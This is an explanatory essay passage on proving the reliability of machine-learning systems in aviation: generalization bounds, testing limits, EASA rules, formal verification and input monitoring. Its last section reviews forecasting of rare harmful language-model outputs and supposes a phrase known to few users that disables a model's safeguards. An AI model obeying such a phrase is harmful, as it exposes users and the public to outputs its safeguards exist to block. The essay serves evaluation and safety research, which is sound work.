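A small average error also doesn't guarantee the right command. The networks estimate a score for each command, and the drone follows the one with the lowest. If two commands' scores differ by 1%, errors of just over half a percent in opposite directions are enough to reverse their order. Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed a near-collision in which the advice switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn a few seconds beforehand. A likely cause was that the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −π to π, although its actual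 direction had barely changed. Failures like this can be too rare to affect the average much.

The values are also uncertain. The team reports a layer-norm bound of 2.2 after training, instead of 0.1, for a retrained version of one of the 45 networks with the same architecture and amount of data. Its bounds based on compression and on the decision boundary were 2.5 and 3.6, so even this favorable case had vacuous bounds.

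The speech results show a weakness in objective LM-14, which checks that a model's test loss stays below its generalization bound. An Airbus model trained on recordings from French airports got 11.4% of the words wrong on similar recordings, but 91% on recordings with other accents and from other airports. The model passed the check because its bound was so high. A model can hardly fail this check when its bound is vacuous, so the team concludes that LM-04 needs tight bounds.

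Test-set bounds need enough data as well. The first test set for lightning strikes had only 11 of them, and the detector found seven. If the strikes were independent, the exact upper bound on the share it misses is 65%. A newer detector reached a precision of 98.9%, so almost all the strikes it reported were real. The team counts this as meeting the target of 95% accuracy, but the detector missed eight of 13 strikes, which would matter more to an inspector.

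Since no single bound was sufficient, the team recommends combining several kinds of evidence, such as learning curves, simulations, conformal prediction and expert analysis of errors. It also cites the rules for large aircraft, which require conservative assumptions where there is uncertainty. This advice is sensible, but the team gives no formula for turning the combined evidence into a failure probability.

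### A billionth per hour

Two papers from 1993 explain why ordinary testing can't show that any software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows that the tests would take too long. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, the three billion failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence would take 34 years.

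Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate, and the assessor starts with no preference among the possible rates. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Strong prior evidence could raise that chance, but most of the confidence would then come from the prior evidence and not from the test.

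The same difficulty would arise with a generalization bound. If the cat classifier were part of a landing system that processed one picture per second, and any mistake were catastrophic, its error rate would have to be below about three in ten trillion. Classifying 10,000 test pictures without a mistake gives an upper bound of 0.03%, which is about a billion times too high.

In practice a single misread picture should rarely cause an accident, because engineers combine many pictures and add other safeguards. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, their failures are independent, and only a simultaneous failure is dangerous, the dangerous failure rate is one in ten billion hours. Testing each system alone would take only about 300,000 hours. But Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish independence at such low rates without observing the joint failures, which again takes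 too long. The objection is at least as strong for neural networks, since different image classifiers tend to misclassify the same pictures.

Road vehicles face a milder version of this problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer needs 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles per hour. If the cars are as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Updating the software during that time creates a different system, so the developer can't simply add up the miles driven by successive versions.

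### What aviation authorities asked for by 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA describes it as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. It applies to systems that assist people or work in a team with them, as Unmanned Airspace reports, and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

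The rules were not yet final in September 2026. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reports that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The two learning objectives that MLEAP tested come from EASA's guidance papers, which prepare for the rules.

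The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through their committee G-34/WG-114. It is a process standard, like DO-178C, aviation's main software standard. Such standards prescribe what developers must do and record, but don't require them to measure a failure rate. This is a reasonable choice given the arguments of 1993, but it doesn't establish how much a given process lowers the failure rate of a trained network.

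### Adding formal verification

Testing alone can't demonstrate these rates, so researchers have tried to add other kinds of evidence. One is *formal verification*, which proves mathematically what a network does on a whole region of inputs, such as every picture that differs from a given one by at most a set amount.

In *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, Walker and Lomuscio (2024) combine such proofs with a test-set bound. They assume that the network makes no mistakes in some region and that they know the probability p that a new input falls in it. The developer must choose the region without using the test set. For large test sets, their main theorem reduces Hoeffding's margin by a factor of about √(1 + p).

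The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the network is right on a region with p = 0.5 and wrong everywhere else, so its true error is 50%. With 10,000 test examples and δ set to one in a million, the theorem gives a margin of 2.15 points. The chance that the test error falls more than 2.15 points below 50% is about nine in a million. The proof drops the verified examples from a sum to which each should contribute the true error.

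In a correct version of the idea, the developer bounds the error outside the verified region using only the test examples that fall there, then multiplies that bound by 1 − p to bound the true error. This reduces Hoeffding's margin to about √(1 − p) times its original size. If the region contains 90% of all inputs, the margin for 10,000 examples falls from 1.2 points to 0.4.

The gain nearly disappears when she uses the exact bound. Suppose the network makes no mistakes on the 10,000 test examples, of which 1,000 lie outside the verified region. The error rate outside that region is then at most 0.3%, so the overall error rate is at most 0.03%, the same bound as without verification. To improve on it, she would have to verify a region that she knows contains more than 99.97% of inputs.

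The main difficulty is knowing p. Walker and Lomuscio suggest estimating it with a confidence interval, but that again requires a sample from the deployment distribution and adds another margin of error. Proofs about small changes to particular images also cover little of the distribution if new images are rarely that close to old ones. Even when the network's answer is proved to stay the same throughout a region, the correct answer may change within it.

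*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) applies formal methods to the training process instead. Its software calculates limits on all the weights that training could reach if someone replaced a given number of examples. This gives a proven value for stability on the actual training set, whereas the MLEAP team had to assume one.

Stability on one training set doesn't bound the average gap over all training sets, so they add a smoothing step. Let ε(S) be the stability on training set S, and define

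B(S) = max over training sets S* of ε(S*) · e^(−βd),

where d is the number of examples in which S* differs from S. Replacing one example changes the logarithm of B by at most β. McDiarmid's inequality, which also appears in the proof of the Rademacher bound, then shows that B on the observed set is unlikely to be far below its average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average gap ≤ B(S) · exp( β√( (n/2) ln(1/δ) ) + nβ²/8 ).

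With β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for every n. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods, in tasks that include training a final classification layer on top of a large language model.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's method requires the set of reachable weights to be bounded, but the software verifies this, so the developer doesn't have to assume it. A more important limitation for certification is that the theorem bounds the average generalization gap over all the training sets the developer might have drawn. An authority has to approve the one network the developer trained, whose gap could be larger than the average. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also sketch a looser bound on that network's gap.

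### Monitoring inputs during use

A system can also check its inputs while it operates. According to Cima and colleagues, performance on unseen data can be guaranteed only if these inputs match the intended distribution. For example, a monitor could detect an infrared picture and hand control to a pilot instead of relying on a classifier trained on ordinary photographs.

In the earlier example, a tenth of the pictures were infrared and the classifier's overall error was 10.9%. If a monitor catches 99% of the infrared pictures, the system acts on a wrong label in only about 1% of cases. The guarantee now depends on the monitor's 99% detection rate, which the developer can bound only with a sample of the unfamiliar inputs that the monitor will receive. She can test the monitor on infrared pictures, but this doesn't tell her how it will respond to a kind of picture she hasn't thought of.

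A monitor that checks each picture separately can also miss a change in proportions. If night pictures rise from 4% to 40% of the total, each one may still look familiar. The developer has to track the proportions over time, which delays the alarm.

The system must also have a safe response when the monitor raises an alarm. If the system assists a pilot, the pilot can take over. EASA's latest guidance paper also explores advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The developer of such a system has to provide another safe fallback and gather evidence for it too.

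### Forecasting rare behavior from smaller samples

Language models pose a similar problem of scale, because developers test them on thousands of prompts and then release them to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

A model's answers are partly random, so each prompt has some probability p of producing a particular harmful output. Jones and colleagues estimate p for each prompt, even when it is tiny, rather than recording only whether a failure occurred. They then look at how the largest p grows with the number of prompts. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions −ln p for the worst prompt falls roughly as a power of the number of prompts.

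Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p of one in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in a million. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has reduced −ln p by a third. If this pattern continues, the worst prompt looks like this:

| Number of prompts | Largest probability of the harmful output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
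| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 1.7% |

*(An invented example. The last three rows are forecasts.)*

An ordinary test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no failures here. The zero-failure rule would then put the average failure rate below 0.3%, but it would not show that some prompts are far more dangerous than others. Jones and colleagues found that their method could predict several undesirable behaviors, including help with making dangerous chemicals, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had used to fit it.

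To forecast beyond the observed prompts, the method assumes that the pattern in them continues. The test-set bound doesn't need this assumption, and no δ limits the probability that the assumption is false. The prompts must also come from the same distribution as those in deployment. If one user in a million knows a phrase that disables the model's safeguards, a sample of 1,000 ordinary prompts will probably contain no sign of it, and the forecast will be too low.
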